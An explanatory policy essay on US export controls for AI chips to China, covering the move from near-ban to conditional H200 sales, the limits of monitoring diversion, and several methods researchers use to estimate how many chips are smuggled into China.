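# Conditional sales of AI chips to China, the black market, and whether control of the hardware survives

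## How US controls on AI chips moved from near-ban to conditional sale

The United States restricts exports of the advanced chips used to train and run artificial intelligence, and China is the main target. From October 2022 the policy was close to a ban. Exporters could apply for a license to sell leading chips to Chinese buyers but had to expect a refusal. Since January 2026 the US government has licensed some chips, chiefly Nvidia's H200, for sale to approved Chinese companies on stated conditions. More powerful chips remain barred, but some reach China through a black market.

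The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes the export rules, grants or refuses licenses and pursues violations. BIS has a harder job under conditional sale than it did under a near-ban. When almost no advanced chip could lawfully go to China, a newly arrived one was a sign of smuggling. Once some arrive lawfully, BIS has to know how many there are, who is using them and for what, even though the chips are in another country's data centers.

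### What the chips do and how US law measures them

Most AI chips are graphics processing units (GPUs), a type of processor that first sold in large numbers for video games. Today's AI models are neural networks, which are very large collections of numbers, called weights, that a computer multiplies and adds to turn an input into an output. Training means adjusting the weights repeatedly until the outputs improve. Running the model, called inference, repeats the arithmetic for every request. GPUs suit both jobs because they perform thousands of these calculations at once.

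Training a leading AI model takes many chips joined by fast network links. Nvidia's *2026 Annual Report* (2026) describes systems that connect up to hundreds of thousands of computing nodes. The number of chips still matters after training, because every user or software agent takes up chip time. Controls on AI chips therefore work mainly by limiting quantity. A few dozen chips that get past the controls change little, but tens of thousands can form a serious training cluster.

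To decide which chips need a license, US rules rely heavily on a measure called total processing performance (TPP). In simplified form:

TPP = trillions of operations per second × bit length of each operation

Bit length is the number of binary digits in each number the chip handles. A multiplication followed by an addition counts as two operations. If a chip can work at several bit lengths, the highest result applies.

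Nvidia's H20, a chip built for the Chinese market, performs 148 trillion 16-bit operations a second, according to Wccftech's *NVIDIA’s China-Compliant H20 GPU Has 41% Fewer Cores & 28% Lower Performance*. Its TPP is therefore 148 × 16 = 2,368. The chip runs twice as fast on 8-bit numbers, which gives the same TPP (296 × 8), so a maker cannot change the score by quoting speeds for shorter numbers. Cao reported in the South China Morning Post that the brokerage Bernstein Research put the H200's TPP at 15,832, which corresponds to 989.5 trillion 16-bit operations a second. That TPP is 6.7 times the H20's.

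| Chip or limit | Trillion 16-bit operations per second | TPP | Memory bandwidth (terabytes per second) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20 | 148 | 2,368 | 4.0 |
| Huawei 910C | 752 | 12,032 | 3.2 |
| Nvidia H200 | 989.5 | 15,832 | 4.8 |
| Ceiling for case-by-case review, January 2026 | n/a | 21,000 | 6.5 |

The figures for the 910C, a chip from the Chinese company Huawei, come from *How Nvidia's H200 Stacks Up Against Chinese AI Chips and Blackwell*; the operation rate is calculated from the TPP. The last column shows memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip can fetch data from its memory, which TPP does not measure. During inference, which means running a trained model, a chip often spends more time waiting for weights to arrive than multiplying them. The H20 has 15% of the H200's TPP but 83% of its memory bandwidth, so it is weak for training but much better for inference.

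### Why the United States can license a chip made in Taiwan

The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes the H200, so the chip can be shipped to China without passing through the United States. Such shipments are still subject to US export law under the foreign direct product rule, which covers a foreign-made item if it is the direct product of certain American technology or software, or if it is made in a plant whose essential equipment is such a product. Advanced chip factories depend on American design software and production machinery, so the rule covers their chips. The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), notes that the version of the rule for advanced computing applies to destinations worldwide.

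A license is permission for a particular transaction. The exporter applies to BIS through an online system, describing the goods and naming the parties, including the final recipient, or "ultimate consignee." BIS consults other departments, normally Defense, State and Energy, and then approves or refuses the application. It can attach conditions to an approval. The license requirement covers reexports and in-country transfers as well as exports from the United States. A reexport is a shipment from one foreign country to another, such as from Malaysia to China. An in-country transfer is a handover to a new party within one country, as when a Chinese firm passes its servers to another firm in China.

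The rules on which transactions need a license are separate from the policy BIS uses to judge applications. Under a presumption of denial, officials refuse unless the applicant shows an exceptional reason to approve. Under case-by-case review, they weigh each application on its merits but can still refuse it. The review policy affects who applies. In *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), the rule that moved the H200 to case-by-case review, BIS estimated that the change would bring 100 more applications a year.

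US export review depends on a chip's route as well as its type. An H200 shipped from the United States to a buyer in China can get case-by-case review. Covington (2026), another law firm, points out that the same chip shipped directly from Taiwan faces a presumption of denial. A Taiwan-made H200 must therefore travel to the United States before it can lawfully go to China. The presumption of denial also applies to an H200 bound for a data center in a third country if the owner's headquarters or ultimate parent company is in China. China belongs to Country Group D:5, the list of countries under a US arms embargo, and US export rules treat Hong Kong as part of China.

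### The sequence of controls

- October 2022: The United States announced controls on sales of advanced chips to China. Nvidia and others responded with new models that met the letter of the limits and kept much of the capability.
- October 2023: BIS rewrote the thresholds to catch those models. By the following February, Fortune (2024) reported, China's share of Nvidia's data center revenue had fallen from as much as a quarter to a mid-single-digit percentage.
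- April to August 2025: The government imposed a license requirement on the H20, then agreed to license it in exchange for 15% of the revenue.
- December 8, 2025: President Trump announced that the United States would allow sales of the H200 to approved customers in China, with a 25% payment to the government.
- January 15, 2026: BIS's new rule took effect. It opened case-by-case review to the H200, its equivalents and weaker chips, provided that the exporter certifies a list of supply, security and testing conditions.
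- November 19, 2026: A further BIS rule took effect, this one a tightening. It requires a license for chips that will serve Chinese-headquartered companies on a large scale over a network, wherever the data center is, and it extends license requirements to five more countries.

Of the last two steps, the January rule made it easier for a Chinese company to own certain American chips, while the November rule made it harder for it to rent them abroad. BIS (2026) presented the November rule as bringing remote access into line with the existing controls on physical shipment.

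### The H20, the first conditional sale

Nvidia made the H20 after the October 2023 controls. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, describes it as a downgraded chip designed specifically to comply with them. For more than a year, Nvidia could sell the H20 to China without a license. It sold $4.6 billion of H20s in the quarter that ended on April 27, 2025, all before the government began requiring a license.

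On April 9 of that year, the government told Nvidia that exports to China now required a license. The official reason, according to Nvidia's subsequent securities filing, was that the chips might be used in, or diverted to, a supercomputer in China (Nvidia, 2025). The requirement covered the H20 and any other chip that matched its memory bandwidth, its interconnect bandwidth (the speed of its links to other chips) or a combination of the two. It did not mention TPP, on which the H20 scored low by design. Officials had in effect decided that the October 2023 thresholds measured the wrong thing, or at least too little. Nvidia first warned of charges of up to $5.5 billion for inventory and purchase commitments, then booked $4.5 billion in the quarterly results it reported in May (Nvidia, 2025).

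The reversal came within months. In July, Nvidia announced that it was applying to sell the H20 again and that the government had assured it of licenses. According to DW, the Commerce Department began issuing them on August 8. Three days later, Trump explained the terms at a press conference. OPB's *Trump says Nvidia will hand the U.S. 15%* (2025) reports that he had asked for 20% of the revenue and that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had negotiated him down to 15%. Nvidia's rival AMD agreed to the same share for its MI308 chip.

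Trump defended the deal by calling the H20 "obsolete" and saying that China already had something like it. He had a point about computing power, since Huawei's older 910B chip has a TPP of 5,120, more than double the H20's. But the H20 has more memory bandwidth than even the newer 910C, and memory bandwidth was what the April requirement had singled out. The condition Trump announced, a share of revenue, does not make a chip any less likely to end up in a supercomputer. The H20 licenses may have carried other terms, but BIS does not publish individual licenses.

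The 15% share of revenue also had a weak legal basis. Bloomberg Law's *Nvidia, AMD Reach Deal to Give US a Cut* (2025) called the deal legally questionable, and the US Constitution forbids taxes on exports. The government never wrote the 15% share into a regulation. Nvidia warned investors that a request for a share of revenue might expose it to litigation, while Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent presented the arrangement as a model for other companies, according to Fortune (2025).

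The August licenses produced little revenue to share. Nvidia's annual report puts H20 sales under them at about $60 million, 15% of which is $9 million. Those sales were roughly 1% of what the company had sold in the quarter before the restriction. Colette Kress, then Nvidia's chief financial officer, told investors in November that sizable orders "never materialized" because of geopolitics and growing competition in China, according to Motley Fool's *Nvidia Q3 2026 Earnings Call Transcript, November 19, 2025 (NVDA)* (2025). The annual report adds that the Chinese government encouraged customers to buy from domestic competitors and discouraged them from buying Nvidia's data center products.

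The H200 program changed how the US government collects its payment. Because the chips have to enter the United States for testing, the government can collect its 25% as an import tariff, which avoids the ban on export taxes. But a conditional sale still needs the consent of the buyer's government. In February 2026 Nvidia received a US license for small amounts of the H200 but did not yet know whether China would let any in. The first deliveries came only in August, to ByteDance and Tencent, under import licenses that Beijing grants one by one. Most of each company's US-licensed allowance, thought to be up to 100,000 chips, had to stay outside the mainland, as James (2026) reported in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*.

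Sales then picked up before stopping again. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter that ended on October 25, 2026, but on November 17 Kress, by then interim chief executive, said that shipments had ceased and gave no reason. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), a Reuters story, also cites an earlier report that around 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong because Beijing had withheld approval for large imports. That number is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's sales, because $2.4 billion spread over 600,000 chips is $4,000 each, a small fraction of what an H200 costs. Either the stockpile includes many chips from outside that quarter's sales or the estimate is too high.

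### From the designer to the data center

Nvidia designs chips but owns no chip factories. TSMC and Samsung make the silicon wafers, SK Hynix, Micron and Samsung supply the memory, and contractors such as Hon Hai and Wistron assemble and test the products. Up to this point, a few large firms handle the goods, and each has a contract and a record of how much it handled.

*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes several ways a chip can reach the customer who will use it. Some customers buy directly from Nvidia. Others buy complete servers, the rack-mounted computers that hold several GPUs each, from builders such as Super Micro, Dell, Lenovo, Gigabyte and HPE. Others go through distributors and resellers. The few big distributors, notably TD Synnex, Ingram Micro and Arrow Electronics, rarely deal with end customers. They sell to a large number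 of resellers, mostly small firms around the world. The chips end up in a data center, whose operator may use them itself or rent them to customers who work remotely.

Diversion, the movement of a chip to a place, user or use that its authorization does not allow, can happen at any of these handovers. Nvidia and the server builders are not responsible for what a distributor or reseller does with the chips unless they have "knowledge" that the company intends to divert them. Under BIS guidance, a warning sign in a transaction creates a duty to inquire, and an exporter may not deliberately keep itself ignorant. Foreign resellers are also liable, on the principle that "the law follows the goods". BIS can impose civil penalties on them by itself, and the Justice Department can indict them and seek extradition. But Avellar and Grunewald caution that tracing a chip through a foreign company's books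 may be impractical without a formal agreement with that company's government.

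## The argument that unmonitored diversion defeats any licensing policy

A license for an AI chip can set conditions on who uses the chip and for what, but the exporter and BIS often lose track of it after it changes hands once or twice. Some critics conclude that no licensing policy can work, because the chips will go to whoever wants them most regardless of what the license says. Whether they are right depends on what the policy is meant to control.

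### Three powers a seller state can keep or lose

Strategic control over a rival's AI hardware means being able to limit the total computing power the rival gets, decide which users and uses get it, and cut off supply later. A government can lose one of these powers and keep the others.

The January 2026 rule tries to limit China's total computing power by capping exports of each chip model to China at half the number sold for use in the United States. *Unpacking the H200 Export Policy* (2026), from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), estimates that Nvidia had sold two million H200s and assumes that 85% went to American customers. Half of that is 850,000, and adding AMD's eligible chip raises the ceiling to about 890,000 H200-equivalents. Washington would appear to have lost control of the total if officials lowered the cap and China's computing power kept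 growing as fast as before because unlicensed chips filled the gap. A few smuggled chips would not be enough to show this.

A government could limit the total number of chips reaching China and still fail to control who gets them. Barred organizations, such as military laboratories, would then get controlled chips about as easily and cheaply as approved buyers do. There is evidence of at least some such leakage. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit networks through public records, lists direct acquisition by universities and research institutions as one of three likely pathways for restricted Nvidia chips into China. Controlling how chips are used is harder than controlling who buys them. CNAS cites a dataset in which nearly three-quarters of the organizations that had won several AI contracts from China's military were civilian firms reporting no state ownership. Even if BIS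 vetted such a firm correctly, its chips could still be used for military work.

Cutting off supply can only stop the buyer from adding more chips, because those already delivered keep running. Washington would have lost even this power if the buyer could keep growing at the same pace after a cut-off by using stockpiles, smuggled chips or good domestic substitutes. Nvidia's unexplained halt in November 2026 may not be a good test, because the company did not say whether the halt was permanent, according to the Reuters story on the announcement. If Beijing caused the halt, it is little evidence of how much leverage Washington has. CNAS had warned in January that China's informal limits on H200 imports preserved China's own option to cut off American chips once it no longer needed them.

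### The argument in steps

The case against licensing can be set out as three premises and a conclusion.

1. A license binds only those chips whose location and user the authorities know.
2. Sellers and officials cannot see most chips after sale.
3. Barred buyers will pay enough to make diversion worthwhile.
4. Therefore, license terms do not determine who gets the chips.

In the strong version of the argument, unmonitored diversion defeats any licensing policy, however well BIS drafts it, while in the weak version a policy fails in proportion to how much diversion goes unseen. Chris McGuire, a former US official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, comes closest to the strong version. He concludes in *The New AI Chip Export Policy to China* that no policy can be "simultaneously permissive, implementable, enforceable, and protective of US national security." One of his reasons is that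 the Commerce Department has few ways to prove that an exporter's certification is false.

Premise 1 is wrong about the law, since license conditions apply to a chip whether or not anyone knows where it is. It is about half right about enforcement, because it holds for conditions on what happens after delivery, such as the ban on military use, but not for conditions that take effect before the chip leaves American hands, which include the cap, the laboratory test and the 25% tariff. BIS can count licensed H200s as they leave the United States without knowing where any of them end up. It can also deter violations without knowing about every chip, because a buyer who hopes for another allocation next year has a reason to comply even if inspectors visit only a few sites.

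Premise 2 has more evidence. Avellar and Grunewald point out that BIS's records show cumulative shipments, not what a data center holds today, and that the general record-keeping rules do not require inventory logs. An inspector may therefore arrive without a reliable list of what should be there. CNAS (2025) noted in June that BIS's enforcement budget had fallen in real terms even though its responsibilities had grown sharply since 2022. In a 2026 indictment of three men linked to the server builder Super Micro, prosecutors also allege that the group shipped servers to China and put non-working replicas with serial-number stickers in their place to deceive inspectors.

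David Sacks, the White House "AI czar," rejected this premise in June 2025. *Trump's AI czar downplays risk AI chip exports could be smuggled* (Alper, 2025) reports that he told an industry audience that server racks are eight feet tall, weigh two tons and "don't walk out doors," so checking on them is very easy. A rack's size makes it hard to hide only if someone comes to inspect it, and the alleged Super Micro replicas were there to satisfy inspectors.

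Nvidia has since moved away from Sacks's view. In 2025 its chief executive, Jensen Huang, was still saying that there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion," according to CyberScoop. Huang resigned in November 2026 but was back in the job by December 3, when he told senators that he believed "computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). He did not say how many, and McGuire (2026), in *After Jensen Huang’s Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, considers that number the most important thing the hearings were supposed to establish.

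Still, "most chips" may overstate the problem for licensed sales. ByteDance and Tencent, which received the first H200s, are large, well-known companies, and BIS knows they bought the chips. It cannot readily see who rents the chips or for what purpose. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) likewise finds the H200 license terms hard to audit and enforce after the sale. Better location checks would weaken premise 2, but they would do little to reveal how a chip is being used, even when it is where it should be.

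Premise 3 is well supported. The Super Micro indictment alone alleges a $2.5 billion scheme, and smuggling on that scale requires paying customers. But barred buyers may not need smugglers, because they can use chips remotely through the cloud, which the Institute for Security and Technology describes as "a path of least resistance" for restricted organizations. Remote access makes the general worry about control more serious, but it also makes the terms of H200 licenses less relevant to that worry, since chips in a Malaysian data center were never under such a license.

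Even if all three premises were true, the strong conclusion would not follow. For license terms to make no difference, unlicensed supply would have to expand to fill any gap, at little extra cost. Chinese AI companies would then have enough chips, but they say they are short of them. *Winning the AI Arms Race Against the Chinese Communist Party* (FDD, 2026), testimony to a House committee from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, quotes several of these companies' scientists. Lin Junyang of Alibaba, for example, put the chance that the world's leading AI company would be Chinese within five years at 20% at most, because of the gap in computing power. Executives who want subsidies or import permits have a motive to claim a shortage, but production estimates support the claim. *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on Banking, Housing, and Urban Affairs* (Feith, 2026) cites figures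 from the Institute for Progress that put Huawei's 2026 output at 1% to 2% of American output, measured in computing power.

The strong version of the argument also counts against a ban, which is itself a licensing policy under which BIS refuses nearly everyone. Chips leak through bans too. The research group Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers brought about 660,000 H100-equivalents of computing power into China through the end of 2025, roughly a third of the country's total, according to Feith. All of that happened before the first licensed H200 arrived. If smuggling on this scale defeats conditional sale, it should defeat the near-ban as well. McGuire avoids this problem because his claim is only about permissive policies, and he recommends denying all AI chip exports to China. Violations are easier to recognize under a ban, which is a reason to prefer it to other leaky policies,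 but this doesn't show that diversion defeats them all.

### Counting the chips in barred hands

The weak version can be written as a sum:

chips in barred hands = (diverted share × licensed sales) + independent smuggling + rented capacity

The diverted share is the fraction of licensed chips that reach a barred user or use, including chips an approved buyer rents to a barred customer. Independent smuggling covers chips never licensed for China, such as those a front company in Southeast Asia buys and sends on to China. Rented capacity means chips outside China that barred users use remotely. Each chip should count only once, and the totals should be in H100-equivalents because chips differ in computing power.

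Suppose the United States licenses 600,000 chips, smugglers bring in another 150,000, and nobody rents. If buyers divert 5% of the licensed chips, barred users get 30,000 of them plus the 150,000 smuggled chips, or 180,000 in all. If they divert 30%, barred users get 330,000. The table adds two cases, one with few licensed sales and one with heavy smuggling. All the figures are assumptions for illustration.

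| Licensed sales | Diverted share | Independent smuggling | Chips in barred hands | Reduction if monitoring ended all diversion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600,000 | 5% | 150,000 | 180,000 | 17% |
| 600,000 | 30% | 150,000 | 330,000 | 55% |
| 60,000 | 30% | 150,000 | 168,000 | 11% |
| 600,000 | 30% | 600,000 | 780,000 | 23% |

Better monitoring of licensed chips matters most when legal sales are large and buyers divert many of the chips. In the second row, cutting the diverted share from 30% to 5% would keep 150,000 chips from barred users, as many as ending smuggling altogether. In the first row, perfect monitoring would stop the diversion of only 30,000 chips, the same number as a 20% cut in smuggling would block. With 600,000 chips licensed and 150,000 smuggled, diversion equals smuggling when buyers divert 25% of the licensed chips. Below that share, an extra investigator would probably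 do more good working on smuggling than visiting licensed buyers.

Many of the complaints in Washington are about the other two terms. Senator Tim Scott named smuggling, intermediaries in third countries and remote access when he opened the December hearing (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). A perfectly enforced H200 license would not stop any of these.

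Monitoring also helps officials decide whether to license more chips, a benefit the last column leaves out. If they know only that the diverted share is between 5% and 30%, they cannot tell whether barred users have 180,000 chips or 330,000. An audit that finds the true figure helps with that decision even if it recovers no chips.

The sum treats smuggling as independent of licensed sales, although legal chips might undercut smugglers or give them cover. It also measures only the power over users, not the total number of chips available to China. That total is 750,000 in both of the first two rows, whether buyers divert 5% of the licensed chips or 30%. Monitoring changes who has the chips but not how many there are, which depends on the number of licenses and the amount of smuggling and renting.

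### The main positions and the best reply to each

Nvidia and Sacks argue that selling chips keeps China dependent on American technology. The first principle in *Statement of Jensen Huang* (Huang, 2026) is that the United States is best served when the world builds its AI infrastructure on American technology. Sacks told The Daily Wire that the way to win a technology race is to have the biggest ecosystem, with everybody building on your products, though he would not sell China the very best chips. Shortly after Trump approved the H200, the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, added that Beijing wants its companies to buy domestic chips anyway, so the American ban was helping Beijing get what it wanted (ITIF, 2025). If the argument is right, sales make the power to cut off supply more valuable, because a cut-off hurts only a buyer who depends on the seller.

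Beijing also understands that the sales are meant to make China dependent on American chips. Four days after Trump's announcement, Sacks himself said that China was "rejecting our chips" because it wanted semiconductor independence, and that it had figured out the plan to take market share from Huawei, according to TTNews' *China Turns Away Nvidia H200 Despite US Export Approval*. FDD's testimony quotes Wei Shaojun, vice chairman of China's semiconductor industry association, who said that the purpose of importing technology is "to catch up better." Feith notes that China came to dominate solar power, batteries and high-speed rail without comparable American controls to provoke it. Washington gains little leverage from a dependence that Beijing can limit whenever it likes by issuing fewer import permits. Defenders of sales can point to the $2.4 billion of licensed chips that Nvidia sold to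 China in a single quarter, but those sales came after Beijing issued permits.

A second group objects to the volume of legal sales and would object even if monitoring were perfect. Feith, a former National Security Council official now at the Hudson Institute, wants to protect the American lead in total computing power, which a licensed chip narrows about as much as a smuggled one. McGuire calculated that a million H200s would raise the AI computing power installed in China in 2026 by 250% compared with domestic chips alone. FDD's testimony calls the license conditions a valiant effort but "not nearly enough." Feith also backs separate bills for direct sales, smuggling and remote access, because he thinks each needs its own remedy.

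One answer to this group is that actual sales can fall well below the cap. At an assumed price of $25,000 per H200, $2.4 billion buys 96,000 chips, about a ninth of what CNAS thought the cap would allow. AI Frontiers' *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China* gives another answer, that sales should be judged by their effect on the American lead in computing power, not by a fixed chip threshold. CNAS partly agrees, accepting that the lead will widen if American computing power keeps tripling every year while exports to China stay fixed. But exports may not stay fixed, because the administration can change the rule or approve sales above the cap. McGuire estimates that the same formula, applied to Nvidia's more powerful Blackwell generation, could allow 2.5 million top-end chips in 2027.

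Avellar and Grunewald argue more modestly that enforcement can be useful even if it doesn't stop all smuggling. A check that smugglers can evade still helps if evading it costs them money. Suppose a smuggler pays $300,000 for a server and has a 10% chance of losing it in transit. To break even, the smuggler must charge about $333,000. If the chance of loss rises to 30%, the price must rise to about $429,000, and some buyers will drop out. But a university department may give up at that price while a military program or a leading AI company pays it. Avellar and Grunewald expect checks on export documents to work mainly against evaders of low to moderate sophistication. Higher costs therefore probably do more to limit the total number of chips smuggled than to keep them from the users who worry Washington most.

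The last position is that diversion must be stopped first. CNAS (September 2025) argued that looser rules make enforcement more necessary. The arithmetic supports this, since if the share of chips diverted stays the same, selling more chips means more are diverted. According to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Chip Smuggling Suspicions Spur Call for Tighter US Export Controls* (2026), McGuire now wants to require licenses worldwide for large exports to untrusted buyers, along with customer checks as strict as those in sanctions enforcement.

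Others want to stop diversion so that the United States can sell more chips abroad. In a letter to the commerce secretary (U.S. Senate, 2026), Senator Tom Cotton and Representative Bill Huizenga asked for mandatory location verification. They conceded that no tool is foolproof but argued that verification would let American companies open new markets. The Center for AI Safety, which campaigns for the same measure, says that without it BIS must choose between broad restrictions and large-scale diversion.

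*The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, gives the best reply to supporters of built-in tracking, which is that it may drive customers away. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged "backdoor" risks in the H20, citing claims that the chips could track their users' locations. Nvidia denied that any backdoor existed, but a rival supplier can profit from the suspicion alone. Losing these customers would not trouble McGuire, who would prefer not to sell to China at all. His difficulty is knowing when diversion is under control, because by his own account nobody outside the trade knows how many chips have been diverted. A government that waits for that point needs a way to measure diversion and a figure it would accept as low enough.

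## Estimating how many chips reach China illegally

In every serious estimate of China's black market in AI chips, the upper bound is several times the lower bound. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), the most detailed, is the source of the 660,000 H100-equivalents mentioned earlier and has a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. It counts chips smuggled into China through the end of 2025, but not chips that Chinese customers rent abroad.

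Researchers convert a chip to H100-equivalents by dividing its peak speed on 8-bit numbers by the H100's, as ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* explains. Epoch AI's figures imply that a B200, from Nvidia's Blackwell generation, counts as about 2.5 H100s and an A100, the H100's predecessor, as about 0.3. The unit matters because smugglers have moved to newer chips, so the same number of chips now provides more computing power.

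### Adding up known cases

The simplest method is to add up the chips in cases alleged by prosecutors and journalists. Epoch AI lists twelve such cases from 2024 and 2025, involving about 157,000 chips with the computing power of 282,000 H100s. Two cases, the alleged Super Micro scheme and Megaspeed, account for 89% of that computing power. Megaspeed is a Singaporean cloud company that, according to Bloomberg, imported far more Nvidia chips than Nvidia later found at its sites.

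This total may be too high, because courts have yet to rule on most of the allegations and some of the chips may never have reached China. In the Super Micro case, prosecutors allege that most of the $2.5 billion of servers went to China, but they specify only $510 million of servers that arrived there. Epoch AI therefore counts between half and all of the $2.5 billion. For Megaspeed, it counts between none and all of the 50,000 missing chips.

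The total may also be too low, since it leaves out every smuggler whom nobody has caught. Epoch AI corrects for both errors. In simplified form:

smuggled total = alleged total × share that is accurate and reached China ÷ share detected

Taking the midpoints for the two big cases cuts the alleged total to about 191,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI assumes that reports are about 80% accurate, which lowers the total to 153,000. It also assumes that investigators and journalists detect about 25% of smuggling, which raises the total to 612,000. Its full simulation, which repeats the calculation with randomly drawn inputs, gives a median of 530,000.

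Most of the uncertainty comes from the detection rate. The same calculation gives 191,000 at a rate of 80% and 1.5 million at 10%, and Epoch AI considers both rates possible. It had little direct evidence, so it looked to other hidden crimes, putting detection at 25% for tax evasion and 33% for corporate fraud.

New cases will probably raise the alleged total. *5G CATS* (Rajaraman, Ladd and colleagues, 2026) points out that investigators usually reconstruct a diversion from shipping and payment records months or years later. One of its examples, an October 2026 indictment alleging more than $300 million in illegal server shipments, came five months after Epoch AI published its list.

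Seizures and procurement records yield far smaller numbers. In June 2026 Malaysian customs officers seized 72 server units worth RM52.9 million, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysian Customs seizes AI chips worth $16.7m at Kuala Lumpur airport* (2026). Fortune's *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026) reported another seizure in October. C4ADS found 56 restricted chips, worth $1.7 million, in six months of purchases by Chinese universities and research institutions. It also found 50 diverted shipments, worth $13.4 million, in trade data for 2023 to 2025. C4ADS counted only chips that the documents mention explicitly and says its figures almost certainly understate the trade.

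### Surveying the sellers

Selling export-controlled chips is legal inside China, so vendors can advertise them. CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) reports 57 listings for servers and 75 for individual GPUs on three Chinese websites. Where sellers gave their stock, it averaged about 1,200 GPUs per server listing and 400 per GPU listing. Applying those averages to all the listings gives 98,400 chips, so CNAS put the implied stock at around 100,000 as of December 2024.

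Some of the listings were probably fake, and two brokers may have advertised the same stock, so this method can count too many chips. It can also miss the biggest deals, which buyers tend to negotiate directly with suppliers. CNAS treats the listings mainly as evidence that a market exists.

Journalists have found larger sellers by interviewing people in the trade. In mid-2024, The Information spoke to participants in eight smuggling networks, each of which showed evidence of H100 deals worth more than $100 million, according to Allen's written testimony to the House science committee. One broker's order of 2,400 H100s cost $120 million, or $50,000 a chip. At that price, the eight networks together would have sold at least 16,000 chips.

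Epoch AI extrapolates from a few sellers to the whole market by multiplying the number of vendors by the number of chips each sells in a year. For 2024 it assumes 38 to 150 vendors, each selling between 204 and 12,000 chips. Because the largest vendors in that range sell 59 times as many chips as the smallest, the estimate depends heavily on a few big sellers whom reporters may not have met. Epoch AI then adds an allowance for companies that arrange their own smuggling, assuming that about 82% of chips pass through brokers. This method gives a median of 700,000 H100-equivalents through 2025, with a range of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

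CNAS also models the supply side of the market. It simulates two kinds of smuggler: shell companies that buy small batches from resellers, and real cloud companies that buy large volumes from server builders or chip makers and send some of them on to China. It then weights the results by how likely it thinks each kind is. Its median estimate for 2024 is about 140,000 chips, but the number could be anywhere from 10,000 to several hundred thousand.

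In July 2025 the Financial Times reported in *Nvidia AI chips worth $1B smuggled to China after Trump export controls* that at least $1 billion of restricted Nvidia chips had reached China in about three months, while the United States was blocking sales of the H20. Its reporters drew on sales contracts, photographs and interviews. Epoch AI converts the $1 billion to about 24,000 chips, or 44,000 H100-equivalents, assuming that 55% were B200s. A full year at that pace would bring in 176,000 H100-equivalents. The $1 billion is better read as a minimum, because the newspaper could report only the sales it found and did not try to estimate the whole market.

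### Black-market prices

The premium of black-market prices over list prices gives some idea of how hard smuggling is, because scarcity and risk push it up. According to CNAS, smuggled chips in 2024 cost not much more than chips bought legally in the United States and took weeks to arrive. Epoch AI says that black-market prices could be 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price.

Part of the disagreement is over the legal price. In one deal on Epoch AI's list, a broker sold 4,800 H100s for $230 million, or about $48,000 each. Epoch AI gives a list price of $37,500 each, so the premium was 28%. Another broker charged $103 million for about 2,000 chips, or $51,500 each, against a list price of about $25,000, a premium of 106%. The two black-market prices are within 8% of each other, and measured against the higher list price, the second premium falls to 37%. The lower list price may be for chips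 alone and the higher one for chips in servers.

The premiums smugglers charge also imply an upper limit on the share of shipments that authorities were stopping. By the earlier break-even calculation for a $300,000 server, a smuggler who charges 28% over cost breaks even after losing 22% of shipments. Smugglers have other expenses and want a profit, so those who stayed in business at that price must have been losing less. CNAS estimates that smugglers in three reported cases in 2024 made about $140 million in profit, compared with BIS's enforcement budget of $55 million.

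The evidence for later years is thinner. In mid-2025 a Chinese distributor told the Financial Times that the market was like a seafood market, with "no shortage." The university purchases that C4ADS found, made between July 2025 and January 2026, averaged about $30,000 a chip. That is well below what brokers charged for H100s in 2024, but the universities may have bought cheaper models, so the lower price does not show that premiums fell. In November 2026 Chinese companies were still offering restricted chips on their websites and in catalogues, according to WireScreen's *The Malaysia–Hong Kong–Russia Chip Pipeline*.

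Even a complete record of black-market prices would not show how many chips reach China illegally. Prices can be low because smuggling is easy or because buyers have lost interest, and in the second case the trade would be small.

### Looking for gaps in stocks and trade records

A more direct method compares the chips a company bought with those that inspectors can find. Bloomberg reported that Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs by November 2025, while Nvidia had located the equivalent of about 86,000 at its sites. The difference is the 50,000 chips in Epoch AI's list. This method doesn't require guessing the detection rate, but it can overcount, because missing chips may be in storage or the owner may have lawfully sold them. It can also undercount if inspectors mistake replicas for working servers.

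The comparison requires knowing both a company's purchases and its sites. It cannot yet cover the whole world because lists of data centers have too many gaps. A chip missing from these lists may be in a lawful data center that nobody has catalogued. A Federal Reserve note (2026) treats the available figures for Chinese computing clusters as lower bounds, citing limited coverage and China's opacity.

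Trade statistics allow a similar comparison between countries. Juniewicz, in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Smuggling would explain this gap, because smugglers have more reason to deceive customs in Malaysia, which has required permits for shipments of American AI chips since 2025, than in China, where selling the chips is legal. The two Malaysian seizures fit this pattern, since the shippers had declared the servers as computer or electric components.

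But two countries' trade figures often differ for innocent reasons, such as disagreement over a shipment's value or origin. Some of the $3.2 billion gap may also be ordinary servers without AI chips. If all of it were AI servers, it would amount to about 64,000 H100s at $50,000 each, or 140,000 H100-equivalents of the newer mix of chips in the Financial Times figure. Either estimate would cover only the Malaysian route, and some of the same servers may appear in the court cases, so adding the two totals could count them twice.

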